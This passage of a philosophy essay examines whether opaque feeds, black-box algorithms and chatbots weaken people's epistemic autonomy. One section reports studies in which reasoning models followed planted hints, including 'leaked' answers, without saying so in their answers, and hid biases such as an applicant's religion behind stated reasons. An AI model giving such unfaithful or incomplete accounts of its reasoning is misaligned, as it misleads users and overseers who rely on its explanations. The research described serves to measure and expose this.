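| Matheson's virtue | Unclear from one belief. She handled the figures well but misunderstood her feed. | Indirectly, because it makes good judgement about the feed harder. |
| Elgin's relational account | Doubtful, if nobody outside the company could examine the rule that chose her posts. | Yes, though opacity to the whole community matters more than opacity to her. |

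Two changes to the story help separate opacity from the filter's other effects. Suppose first that the software had withheld a major correction by the statistics office. The voter might well reject her belief on hearing the full story, so the belief could fail Christman's condition. One could also argue, under Carter's first clause, that she was no longer in a suitable situation to use her competences, although she could still shed the belief. The filter would be exactly as secret as before, so these differences would be due to the omission.

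Suppose the software had selected the same harmless posts but the company had openly explained how. She would have the same evidence about rents, and most of the verdicts would stay the same. The verdict would be more favorable under Scanlon's version, because she could now give a reason for trusting the selection, and under any version of endorsement that requires her to know how her material reached her. Under Elgin's account, it might be more favorable even if she never read the explanation, because researchers and journalists could test the public rule and object to it, and she could rely on their scrutiny much as she relies on the statistics office.

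Opacity therefore matters in itself only on accounts that require a person, or her community, to be able to assess the sources of her beliefs. These requirements are demanding, and Scanlon's would also threaten beliefs learned from schoolbooks if it applied to every belief separately. Elgin's is easier to meet because people can share the work of checking.

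## Arguments about hidden filtering in feeds and search

An influential argument about hidden filters also rests on a requirement to assess one's sources. In *Justified Belief in a Digital Age*, Miller and Record (2013) argue that people's ignorance of how a filter works makes the beliefs they form from it less justified. This is a claim about whether people have good enough grounds for their beliefs, not about autonomy, which concerns whether the beliefs are their own. Miller and Record ask whether people would be better off if they could see how the filters work, and leave aside whether people know more with Google and Facebook than they would without them.

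Their main example comes from *The Filter Bubble* (2011), by the activist Eli Pariser. In spring 2010, while the Deepwater Horizon well was leaking oil into the Gulf of Mexico, Pariser asked two friends to search Google for "BP". Both were educated, left-leaning white women from the American Northeast. One friend's first page of results had links about the spill, while the other's mentioned it only in an advertisement from BP. Neither could tell from her own results that the other's were different.

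Two searches are too few to show how often this happens. Miller and Record accept that the effect of filters on people's beliefs is partly an empirical question, and they cite a 2012 Facebook study which reported that most of the information users saw came from contacts they rarely interacted with. Their argument depends only on the weaker claim that nobody has good reason to think filters select for truth or completeness. Companies that compete for attention tend to prefer content that is interesting or comforting.

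### The duty to check

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A belief is justified only if the person formed it responsibly, which means doing what her situation requires, as far as she can, to reach true and rational beliefs.
2. People who form beliefs from online sources normally have to find out, as far as they can, whether the information is unbiased and complete enough for the judgement they are making.
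3. Because filters are secret, people cannot find this out by examining them.
4. People can usually make up for this by consulting other sources, which is fairly easy.
5. Therefore, if someone bases a belief mainly on filtered material and makes no further checks, it is less justified than it would be if she knew how the filter worked or used other sources. It may not be justified at all.

Premise 1 comes from an article that Hilary Kornblith published in 1983, long before he attacked reflection. The two positions are compatible because responsible belief, in this sense, depends on what people do, such as asking a colleague or looking something up, and does not require them to examine their own minds. People's duties vary with their roles, which can be informal. For example, if someone asks George whether a restaurant takes reservations, George becomes responsible for finding out.

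These duties require only what is practicable. If you phone a colleague to ask whether a letter has arrived, you expect her to look through the post before she answers, but you would not blame her for missing a letter that slipped behind a desk. New technology can raise the standard. Olympic judges used to pick sprint winners by eye, but once photo-finish cameras were available, judges had to use them in close races. Technology can also lower the standard by blocking access to information that people used to have.

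This limit might seem to let users off. If secrecy makes a check impossible, nobody has a duty to carry it out, and the belief should then count as responsible. Miller and Record avoid this result by separating what a person must do from what she may believe afterwards. Someone who has made every practicable check may stop investigating, but if she still lacks adequate evidence she should suspend judgement. They describe three ways in which a belief can fail to be justified, and the voter could fall into any of them:

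- **She could have checked but did not.** For example, her local newspaper had summarised the research on rent control, and she never looked at it.
- **She checked properly, but the evidence does not support her belief.** This often happens when the belief is false.
- **The necessary check is technologically impossible.** Suppose the only information about rents on her street is in her neighbours' posts, and the platform offers no way to see those that the software leaves out.

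Most users who rely on their feeds alone would fail in the first way because, as Miller and Record put it, "we do not live in a bubbled world". They suggest reading the headlines on major news sites, watching the evening news, or visiting the profiles of friends whose posts have stopped appearing. Clicking on those friends' posts may also make the filter show more of them. Users can do all this without knowing how the algorithm works, as long as they know it might be biased, much as a statistician can partly correct for a measurement error without knowing its cause. A user with no other sources can hold the belief less firmly, or believe only that a certain site reports it.

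Secrecy matters less to this argument than it first appears. The voter's belief can become justified if she reads the newspaper's summary, even though the filter stays secret. And if the platform fully explained its ranking but she ignored the explanation, she would still have failed to check. Secrecy does remove the most direct way of checking, which makes the comparative conclusion plausible, but a belief that is less justified than it might have been can still be well justified.

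The argument also does not show that unchecked beliefs belong to someone else. Miller and Record hold users responsible for failing to check, and holding the voter responsible for her belief about rent control makes sense only if the belief is, to some extent, hers.

Mattioni (2024), in *Is Epistemic Autonomy Technologically Possible Within Social Media?*, examines how far platforms allow users to exercise epistemic vigilance towards their sources and the platform's recommendations. Epistemic vigilance is the monitoring people do, often without noticing, of whether a speaker is trustworthy and a claim is plausible. Mattioni proposes making platforms less opaque to increase users' autonomy. The voter can be vigilant about the stranger who attacked supporters of rent control, for instance by looking through his earlier posts. But she could judge each of twenty posts correctly and still not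 notice that the collection was one-sided.

If users cannot monitor the selection, some of the responsibility plausibly falls on the companies. In a later paper, *People, posts, and platforms*, Miller and Record hold that platforms bear epistemic responsibility for the content they carry. But they are reluctant to let a few huge corporations filter content for truth, because the corporations would then in effect decide what is true.

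### Why other theories of justification miss the problem

Miller and Record adopt their account of responsible belief because they think the main alternatives have trouble with hidden filters. Evidentialists such as Earl Conee and Richard Feldman hold that a belief is justified if the evidence in the person's mind at the time supports it. The voter may do well by this standard, as she did under Smithies's test, because the posts she missed are not part of her evidence. Miller and Record think this is too generous, since her evidence may look strong only because of the filter. Conee and Feldman would answer that any duty to gather more evidence is moral or practical and does not affect whether her belief is justified now.

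The dispute partly concerns a case of Kornblith's. Jones, a conceited young physicist, presents a theory to his colleagues, and a senior colleague criticises it harshly. Jones is too busy admiring his own work to notice. Conee and Feldman say his belief is as justified as before, because his evidence has not changed. Kornblith says it is not, because Jones has been irresponsible. Miller and Record agree with Kornblith and add that people depend on others for evidence and for finding their mistakes.

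Miller and Record's verdict on Jones is attractive, but a critic objected to Jones in person, whereas nothing on the voter's screen suggests that an objection exists. The Jones case shows that people can lose justification by ignoring an objection put to them. It gives much weaker support to the idea that they can lose it by failing to look for an objection they have no reason to suspect. To support that idea, Miller and Record need the further claim that internet users ought to know about filtering.

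Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that generally produces true beliefs. Suppose two people with equally good minds type the same words into Google, and personalisation gives one of them much better results. If the process includes only what happens in their heads, reliabilists cannot explain why one person's belief is better justified than the other's. If it also includes the filter, they can, but it becomes hard to separate the thinker from the machine. Miller and Record prefer to ask what each person did to check. They suspect that a reliabilist could accept this, since responsible inquiry tends to be reliable.

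Theories of testimony are no better suited to the problem because they are about whether a speaker is sincere and competent. Every author in the voter's feed could be both, but the problem lies in which authors she hears from over the two weeks. A ranking formula selects them, and it makes no sense to call a formula sincere or insincere.

### Reliable instruments that nobody can inspect

Some philosophers have extended reliabilism to machines, and their position supports an objection to Miller and Record. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, imagine dose-AI, a system that calculates chemotherapy doses by a method no human can follow. According to their view, computational reliabilism, medical staff are justified in believing its results if it produces trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can support its reliability:

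- Engineers compare its output with known solutions and with experimental data.
- They test whether its results reflect core features of the model or are artefacts of a poor simplification.
- Similar systems have a record of successes and failures.
- Experts in the field assess the system.

If this is right, ignorance of a system's workings need not weaken a belief. Durán and Jongsma also doubt that looking inside would help much. Developers often explain a black box with a second program that shows which factors led to a result. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) describes one called LIME, which can show that a diagnosis of flu rested on the patient's sneezing and headache. But Durán and Jongsma point out that the user then needs a reason to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. A label such as "You are seeing this because you follow housing news" raises the same problem.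 Durán and Jongsma still count transparency as one indicator of reliability among several.

In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) found some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still saw reasons for fear. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma acknowledged that the most prominent worry was about offering computational reliabilism as an alternative to transparency.

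Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, oppose the reliabilist view with the case of a doctor who uses an opaque but very reliable system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. The prediction is correct, but the system could malfunction without the doctor being able to tell. Schmidt and colleagues argue that he is lucky to be right and therefore does not know. They rely on a version of the safety condition, roughly that a person knows something only if her belief could not easily have been false. They assess this from the doctor's perspective and conclude that he fails the condition even though he has evidence that the system is reliable.

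The two positions are largely compatible, because a doctor could have the justified belief that Durán and Jongsma defend without the knowledge that Schmidt and colleagues deny. Durán and Jongsma also argue that a justified belief in a result does not by itself justify acting on it, since doctor and patient still have to weigh risks and values. The argument from safety might rule out knowledge even from a laboratory's blood test, because a doctor who relies on one may be equally unable to detect a fault. Schmidt and colleagues limit the argument to cases that combine opacity, possible malfunction, high stakes and no way to check. The voter is better placed than a doctor in such a case because she can look up the research on rent control herself.

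The main difficulty with applying computational reliabilism to feeds is that a recommender can do its task reliably without justifying its users' beliefs. Dose-AI's task is to give correct doses, whereas the feed's is to predict what the voter will reply to, which it could do perfectly without giving her a fair sample of the arguments. Durán illustrates the problem with a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to classify about 1,850 ID photographs as showing criminals or non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the original result did not look like a quirk of the training method. Durán nevertheless denies that such a result could justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. The network was technically accurate at sorting photographs,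 but there was no sound scientific basis for inferring criminality from a face.

Computational reliabilism therefore doesn't support the voter's trust in her feed as it stands. It suggests, though, that she would have a good reason to rely on the feed if a university regularly compared the posts it showed with those it left out, and found the selection consistently fair. This would be true even if no one could explain how the network computed its scores.

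*Critical Engagement*, an article on medical AI, argues that transparency lets doctors assess a system's reasons as they would a colleague's and improve their own judgement, a benefit that reliability testing does not provide. A list of predicted replies would help little with this, since it contains no reasons for or against rent control.

### Newspapers, friends and brains

Hidden selection was common long before recommender systems. Newspaper readers do not see the stories that editors rejected, and a friend who shares an article rarely lists the ones he decided against. Pariser argues, and Miller and Record agree, that recommender systems' filters differ from these earlier kinds of selection because they are personal, invisible and involuntary.

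Even a specialised channel such as the Food Network broadcasts the same programmes to many people, whereas a filter makes a separate selection for each user, which makes errors harder for others to notice. If a newspaper leaves out the case for rent control, a rival paper or an angry reader can point this out to everyone, but nobody else sees the voter's feed. *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* describes a related problem, "epistemic fragmentation", in which people who could act on an issue never learn of it, while the provider may know more about its users than they do. But personal selection is not new either, since a friend who knows the voter well also chooses articles for her.

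Many users do not know that filters exist, and those who do cannot tell how they work. This invisibility is the only one of Pariser's three differences that is about opacity. It separates filters from newspapers less than it seems to, because newspaper readers know that editors select stories but seldom know which stories the editors dropped. A voter who knows that her feed is selective is in much the same position.

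Pariser's claim that filters are involuntary rests partly on his own experience. He is politically liberal, and his conservative friends gradually disappeared from his Facebook feed although he had never asked to exclude them. People do choose their newspapers, but they choose a general outlook and not the particular omissions. Schooling is less voluntary than using a feed or reading a newspaper, so if involuntary and invisible selection were enough to undermine a belief, it would undermine beliefs learned from schoolbooks too.

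The differences Pariser describes therefore matter mainly in combination. Pupils can't see a school syllabus, but teachers, parents and journalists can. A friend's selection is personal, but the voter knows him and can ask for his reasons. A personalised feed that nobody outside the company can examine has neither safeguard. Newspapers also check facts before they publish, which, as the philosopher Alvin Goldman emphasises, relieves readers of part of the work. A feed may show articles from such newspapers, but their fact-checkers have no say in which articles the software selects.

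The comparison with brains concerns a different kind of opacity. No one can inspect the neurons behind a friend's advice, and few people worry about that. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen overlooks such similarities between humans and AI systems. Koskinen holds that scientific trust requires someone who can explain, on request, the criteria behind a classification. Peters agrees that scientists must be able to trust one another but denies that this requires full transparency of the AI systems they use. Durán and Jongsma cite a related argument by John Zerilli and colleagues, who deny that AI must meet a higher standard of transparency than human decision-makers.

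These arguments succeed against the demand that people understand every step of a computation, but they are weaker against the demand that people know what a feed was designed to select. Knowing that is more like knowing whether a friend who recommends a product earns a commission on it.

### Whether users have an excuse

Miller and Record argue that ignorance can be culpable, and that ignorance of filtering typically is. They are responding to the objection that someone who has never heard of filtering has no reason to look for what it left out, so it seems unfair to say that she neglected a duty. Someone who defends a belief by saying it came from the top Google result has not given a good answer to how she knows it. On their view, she should have realised that the top result might be biased, even if she had never heard of personalisation.

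This is persuasive for adults who use search engines every day, but less so for a child or someone who has just got online. In any case, an excuse does not justify a belief. A juror who trusts a witness with a flawless false identity may be blameless, but his belief may still rest on very poor grounds. Miller and Record cannot separate blamelessness from justification as easily, because they define justification in terms of responsibility. But they also hold that a person with inadequate evidence should suspend judgement, however hard she has tried, so their view allows that some users did nothing wrong and still should not be confident.

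Checking one belief against a newspaper is easy, but no one can check everything they pick up from hundreds of posts. Miller and Record allow for this by letting the duty vary with the case, and they accept that people can gain justified beliefs from partial evidence where no monitoring is required. The voter should probably check her view of rent control before she votes on it, but she need not check a post about a café's opening hours.

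### Manipulation

Critics of feeds also accuse companies of manipulating their users. Manipulation normally involves one person steering another, whereas Miller and Record's worry would apply to a secret filter even if no one were trying to influence anybody. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". According to Graff's *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (2025), they also require that the influencer intend the influence to be hidden.

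Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account also requires the influence to exploit the person's weaknesses. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, recounts one of their examples, a leaked document in which Facebook said it could work out when young people felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". An advertiser could use this information to reach teenagers when they were least confident. Facebook denied that it had used the information to target advertisements. Susser et al. think such influence prevents people from making decisions they can recognise and endorse as their own, which makes the charge similar to the argument from opacity.

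Hidden influence differs from a hidden algorithm. Even if a company published its code, a tired reader might not notice that a feed was exploiting her anxiety.

In *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), Michael Klenk argues that manipulation is always careless but only sometimes hidden. If someone makes a friend feel guilty until he lends her money, she manipulates him even if he knows exactly what she is doing. On Klenk's view, this is manipulation because she chose her method for its effectiveness and did not care whether it helped him see good reasons to lend. A feed that selects posts for the replies they are likely to get seems to fit this description. If so, X's publication of its weights did not answer the charge of manipulation.

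Neil Levy's work on nudges supports a more favourable view of hidden influence. A nudge changes how options are presented without removing any of them or making them much more expensive or difficult to choose, as when an employer enrols new staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. In *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink* (2019), Levy argues that nudges give people reasons, rejecting the criticism that they bypass reasoning. Employees may sensibly take the default as an implicit recommendation from someone who knows about pensions, and by staying in the plan they respond to that evidence, even if they never think about it.

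The top place in a feed could work in the same way. If the voter takes a post's position as a sign that it is important, she is using higher-order evidence in an ordinary way. But position is good evidence only if it tracks importance, and on X it depends largely on predicted responses, so she would be responding rationally to a misleading signal. Her ignorance of the ranking rule contributes directly to this mistake. If she knew that the top post was there because she would probably reply to it, she would have less reason to think it important. Levy's defence of nudges therefore leaves a real objection to opacity, based on misleading evidence rather than bypassed reasoning.

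Graff also argues that manipulation is a difficult charge to make because it is hard to find anyone with the required intention. Philosophers disagree about whether companies have intentions, and a company's carefully managed statements are poor evidence of them anyway. Individual employees may never have foreseen the effect, and few people would want to rest their case on the intentions of an algorithm. Jessica Pepp and colleagues avoid this problem by asking whether a system's behaviour occurs partly because it tends to influence people in a certain way. Graff thinks this is an improvement but objects that, with complex neural networks, nobody may be able to establish why a given output occurred, in which case opacity protects companies by making the charge hard to prove.

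### One's own reasons

Graff proposes asking whether a company predictably and avoidably puts its users' autonomy at risk, regardless of what it intends. A landlord who exposes tenants to asbestos wrongs them even if he means no harm and nobody falls ill. On this view, a person lives autonomously only if she can respond to good reasons often enough and her decisions fit reasonably well with her own commitments and plans.

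Graff's example is Alice, who has decided to spend her free evenings learning French. One evening she sees photos of her friends at parties on a fictional social network and begins to feel that she stays at home too much. She then sees an advertisement for concert tickets and buys two. The algorithm has learned that people like her tend to click on such advertisements after seeing such photos, especially in the evening. Alice has a reason to go, since she would probably enjoy the concert. But it appeals to her mainly because of a passing mood, and it has nothing to do with her plan for her evenings. One concert does no harm, but if the same thing happens every week, she never learns French and may eventually stop thinking of herself as someone who cares about languages.

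Explanations help with only part of this. Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" feature can show a user that she saw an ad for bath bombs because she had looked at pages about hair care. If Alice learned from the network that her activity suggested an interest in livelier evenings, she could consider whether she really wanted them, and her choice would be more responsive to reasons. But the second harm would largely remain, because the photos would still have made her insecure and the concert would still compete with her French.

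Graff presents such cases as illustrations and does not claim to show how often the harm occurs. The account also needs adjusting before it applies to belief. Alice can judge a concert by whether it fits her plans, but a belief about rent control is no better for fitting the voter's plans. If the voter owned several flats, opposition to rent control would suit her but could still be poorly supported. Graff's requirement of coherence applies more naturally to inquiry. A feed might keep drawing the voter into quarrels about a politician's remarks when she had meant to find out what happened to rents in other cities. Even if all her beliefs were true and well supported, the feed would have strongly influenced which questions she thought about.

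### Authenticity and self-understanding

Brown makes a similar criticism in terms of authenticity. On this account, being authentic requires at least that a person act on desires she endorses on reflection, as in Frankfurt's theory, and that she understand herself well enough to know what those desires are. Brown shares Lazar and colleagues' objection that recommenders learn from behaviour, which is a poor guide to such desires. Suppose someone stops scrolling and a video plays for twelve seconds. He may have enjoyed it and want more like it. He may have found it eye-catching but a waste of time, watched it because he hated it, or looked up to answer his wife. The system records twelve seconds of viewing in each case and is likely to show him similar videos. Brown would have platforms ask users what they want to see.

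Recommendations can also help people understand themselves. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". The recommendations prompted her to ask whether she was bisexual but did not settle the question. Brown compares such recommendations with advice from friends, who sometimes notice things about a person that introspection misses.

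Casey Doyle has argued that people should not learn about their own minds from algorithms in this way, because such systems make inferences about groups and anyone who accepts the output gives up making up their own mind. Doyle gives the example of a man whose wristband infers emotions from tone of voice, and who announces that he must be angry because the band detected anger. Brown replies that the objection applies only to people who accept the output without reflection. House considered the output along with everything else she knew about herself.

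Opacity does more damage in a case that Brown invents. Farah grew up in a conservative Muslim family and now regards herself as a progressive Muslim. Her feed fills up with posts for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and starts seeing less of her relatives. The software chose the posts mainly because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London where many Muslims live. One accurate sentence about the role of her location would have corrected her. Farah formed a false belief because she had to guess why the posts were there, not because the posts persuaded her. This is an unusually clear case of harm from opacity itself, but it is fictional, and it concerns a belief about how the feed classified her rather than about the subject of the posts.

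The explanation would have to be specific. Telling Farah that "users like you" engaged with similar content would not have helped her, because she needed to know whether she resembled those users in her behaviour or her address. Brown accepts that such explanations are hard to produce for the most complex systems. Giving users full control also has a drawback. If House could have specified in advance everything that Netflix and Spotify showed her, she would probably never have asked for what turned out to matter. Brown proposes combining control with information, for instance by telling users that they often engage with content popular in a certain group and asking whether they want more of it.

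Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola write, in a passage that Graff quotes, that recommenders help construct users' identities in ways that "may or may not be responsive to their view of themselves". They accept that autonomy is compatible with outside influence, so on their view only influence that ignores how a person sees herself or hinders her development threatens it.

Much of the debate about explaining algorithms concerns a different harm. Bram Vaassen's *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) is about algorithms that judge people, for example in bail hearings, medical diagnosis and recruitment. A job applicant who gets an unexplained rejection does not know what to change before she applies again, which makes it harder for her to shape her life according to her goals. This can happen even if she has no false beliefs and no one has influenced her opinions. Vaassen's argument is a good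 reason to explain decisions to the people they affect, but it does not support the claim that hidden ranking makes the voter's beliefs less her own.

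## Arguments about forming beliefs with chatbots

A feed shows the voter posts, and any reasons she finds in them come from the people who wrote them. The chatbot she consulted on the last evening gave her a conclusion and an argument for it. She can ask what a step means, request the best objection or ask for sources. This seems to restore the reflective access that a hidden filter takes away, because the reasons for her belief are on her screen and she can go over them as often as she likes.

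She has also lost the ability to see where each claim comes from. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc point out in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that search engines and feeds leave people with separate documents to compare, whereas a chatbot merges its sources into a single answer. In her feed, the voter could see that a stranger wrote the attack and that someone she follows wrote the research summary. The chatbot's four paragraphs are all written in the same tone, and she cannot tell which sentence rests on a large study and which on a landlords' press release.

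### Taking a chatbot's word

The voter can judge part of the answer for herself, because she can see why builders who expect to earn less would build less. But unless she looks it up, she has to take the chatbot's word on whether building actually fell in cities that capped rents.

It is unclear whether believing a chatbot counts as taking someone's word. In ordinary testimony, a person says what they believe, and deserves blame for lying. Marchal, Chan and colleagues note in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) that some scholars deny that AI systems have justified beliefs or intend to communicate anything. Ori Freiman has proposed a separate category, "technology-based belief", which Coeckelbergh (2025) discusses in *AI and Epistemic Agency*. Learning from a chatbot differs from testimony because no person is the source of the claim, but the claim still comes in ordinary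 language, unlike a thermometer reading.

How a chatbot is classified matters less than what could justify trusting it. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, set aside what chatbots believe. They would base trust on demonstrated competence, falsifiability and good epistemic conduct, with technical records of where information came from. Testers can establish competence without looking inside the system, much as computational reliabilists recommend for medical software. But a good record on dates and dosages gives the voter little assurance about rent control. Much of that dispute is about how to weigh harms to different people, so she needs to know whose arguments she is reading.

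### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

A chatbot's stated reasons reveal why it gave an answer only if they reflect what produced that answer. Researchers call such reasoning faithful. They often test for it by deliberately introducing something that could influence the answer and checking whether the model mentions it.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. All were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of misleading hint. One kind attributed a wrong answer to a professor, and another presented it as leaked information. Where a hint changed the answer, Young checked the working for an acknowledgement of the hint's influence. The share of these cases with an acknowledgement ranged from 39.7 per cent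 for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. In a 2025 study with the same kinds of hint, the figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 25 per cent.

People often read only a model's final answer, so Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared that answer with the model's working. Young took 10,506 cases in which a hint suggested a wrong answer and the model gave it, and counted the words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked", in each.

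| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the working and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the working | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have found a sign of the hint in about a third of cases. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the best score for its working, mentioned the hint in its working but not in its answer 92.5 per cent of the time. Models most often disclosed following the professor, whom they mentioned in both the working and the answer in 58.8 per cent of cases. When the hint was leaked or unauthorised information, words that pointed to it appeared only in the working in 62.7 per cent of cases.

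These figures are rough. A keyword count misses paraphrases, and it counts a word like "source" as a mention of the hint even when it refers to something else. Young also found that the choice of classification method can change the measured rate by up to 30 percentage points. The answer to a multiple-choice question may also be very short, which leaves little room to mention the hint. Still, the gap between working and answer is so large that poor measurement is unlikely to explain all of it.

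Similar omissions occur in tasks more realistic than those with planted hints. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had seven models decide on job candidates, loans and university admissions. They varied one feature of an application at a time and looked for features that shifted decisions but rarely appeared among the stated reasons. Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Religion appeared among the stated reasons in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one response and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other.

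Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Suppose a model says that a patient probably has heart disease. An observer guesses what it would say about a slightly different patient, first without seeing its explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

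gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them, their error rate falls by 30 per cent (0.09 / 0.30). Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, this gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. Explanations written by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. Models therefore seem to have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

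But between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations misled all five of the language models used as observers. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers of deaths are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the principle it cited had not determined its choices.

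All these models date from 2025 or early 2026, and newer ones may do better or worse. On this evidence, the voter can learn something about what drove a chatbot's answer from the reasons it gives, but those reasons can leave out the influence she would most want to know about.

### When the argument is good anyway

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot about rent caps, and its answer focuses on landlords' costs because its stored notes record that she rents out a flat. The answer does not mention the notes. This does not make the claim that rent caps discourage building any less true, and rejecting the claim merely because of where it came from would be an example of the genetic fallacy. If she had asked for a geometry proof instead, she could have checked every line without needing to know why she was given that proof rather than another.

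Unlike a question in geometry, rent control can have good arguments on both sides. A cap may discourage building but also keep elderly tenants in their homes. Deciding how to vote means weighing such effects, and the hidden notes influenced which ones she read about. Similarly, in the loan decisions, heavy debt is a real reason to refuse a loan and creditworthiness is a real reason to grant one, so each response seems reasonable on its own. An applicant normally sees only one response, and would have to see both to suspect that religion had made the difference.

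So the voter can have a sound argument and still be unable to tell whether the system chose it fairly. She is also less able to predict what the system will tell her next. A user who believed GPT-5.2's stated principle would have expected the same verdict after the swap, and might have trusted its advice on other questions because of a principle it did not follow.

She can recover part of this by starting a new conversation without the stored notes, saying that she is a tenant, and comparing the answers. Most feeds don't allow such a test. The test would reveal a large effect, but she would almost certainly miss one of 3.7 percentage points, since Arcuschin and colleagues compared thousands of responses to find it. If she did discover that the notes influenced the answers, she would have good reason to ask for the other side, but no reason yet to change her mind.

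### Borrowed words and offloaded beliefs

Even if a chatbot's explanations were always faithful, there would still be worries about how people take up what they read. The philosopher Christian Seidel described one at a conference in Freiburg in July 2026. According to CompPhil²MMAE's *Epistemic Autonomy & LLM-Enhanced Deliberation*, a summary of the talk on a research group's website, people may accept a chatbot's formulation of a thought as their own belief too early. Suppose the voter types that something about rent control bothers her, and the chatbot replies that the policy protects insiders at the expense of outsiders. She feels that this is exactly what she meant. But perhaps what really bothered her was that landlords stop doing repairs when rents are low, and she would have realized this after ten more minutes of thought. In that case, she now has a different belief and remembers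 it as the one she started with.

An eloquent friend can have the same effect, and Seidel accepts that the risk exists with any conversation partner who is roughly one's equal. The risk grows when people talk to chatbots instead of consulting dictionaries and databases, and when they hand over summarising and translating, which are often part of working out what one thinks. Conversations with chatbots can also help people notice reasons and draw distinctions. Seidel treats autonomy as a set of abilities to manage one's own epistemic affairs, resist interference and take part in shared inquiries that affect oneself. On this view, chatbots increase or reduce autonomy by strengthening or weakening these abilities. Opacity has little to do with the borrowed phrase, because the voter can read it but overlooks a fact about her own thinking.

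Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, describe people who let a system do part of the believing for them. In a full case of belief offloading:

1. the person adopts a belief partly because of how an AI system framed or recommended it;
2. she reasons from the belief or acts on it;
3. the belief lasts and continues to guide what she thinks and does.

One of their examples is a user who wants help wording a message about a romantic partner's behaviour. Asking for wording is ordinary cognitive offloading, like keeping passwords on a computer. But the chatbot may add that the partner was inconsiderate. If the user starts an argument on that basis and from then on interprets the partner's behaviour as disrespect, she has offloaded a belief. She may feel entirely autonomous throughout, because the first condition concerns what caused the belief, not what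 she is aware of.

On their own, these conditions are too broad. Someone persuaded by a good book seems to meet all three. Guingrich and colleagues respond to this kind of worry by saying that a chatbot composes a claim the user would not have come up with, rather than merely passing on someone's belief. But authors also tell readers things they would not have thought of, and it is hard to see why a belief should be less one's own because its source had no opinion.

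Their distinction between delegating and offloading is more helpful. Someone who delegates asks the chatbot to collect arguments and makes up her own mind, while someone who offloads accepts a claim mainly because the chatbot endorsed it, or keeps it only as long as the chatbot affirms it. A researcher could find out which the voter did by telling her that the chatbot now gives the opposite answer, without saying why. Some loss of confidence would be reasonable, as it would be if a knowledgeable friend changed his mind. If she switched sides at once, her belief probably never rested on the argument about builders.

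### Fluency in place of judgement

Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language takes the place of evaluation, giving people "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". To explain it, they compare human judgement with text generation at seven stages. For example, people start from perception and social experience, while a language model starts from text. People can also notice that they are unsure and hold back, whereas a model, on this account, is under pressure to produce a confident answer. Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that Epistemia can persist even when the answers are accurate.

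Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning but reject the comparison, which sets a person who has colleagues, instruments and institutions against a model without the search tools, users and organisations that surround it in practice. People also reason badly from correlations and express too much confidence, and much of their reliability comes from written records and other people's criticism. Astronomers learn from a telescope, although it perceives nothing, because they have procedures for checking its output. Cabitza and Colombo would therefore assess the whole practice of prompting a model, interpreting and verifying its text, and taking responsibility for using it.

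Their reply is convincing, and it also helps show where the danger lies. A doctor can read each letter that a hospital's chatbot drafts before signing it, but the voter is alone, and nobody checks the chatbot's answer before she votes. Opacity adds to the danger because a smooth answer hides disagreements among its sources that might have led her to look further, though a list of those sources would help only if she read it.

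### Changing one's mind and being agreed with

Coeckelbergh is mainly concerned with what happens when someone wants to give up a belief. He uses the example of Claire, from the philosopher Patrick Bondy (2015). Claire grew up among racists and came to believe that white people are superior, but has since learned that science does not support this. Coeckelbergh argues that AI, especially in social media, could make it harder for her to change. Propagandists may use AI to target her. AI may also help surround her with people who share the old belief, or keep showing her statistics, such as a correlation between skin colour and success in her society, that she mistakes for evidence of a cause. She would still be free to change her mind, but keeping the belief would take less effort.

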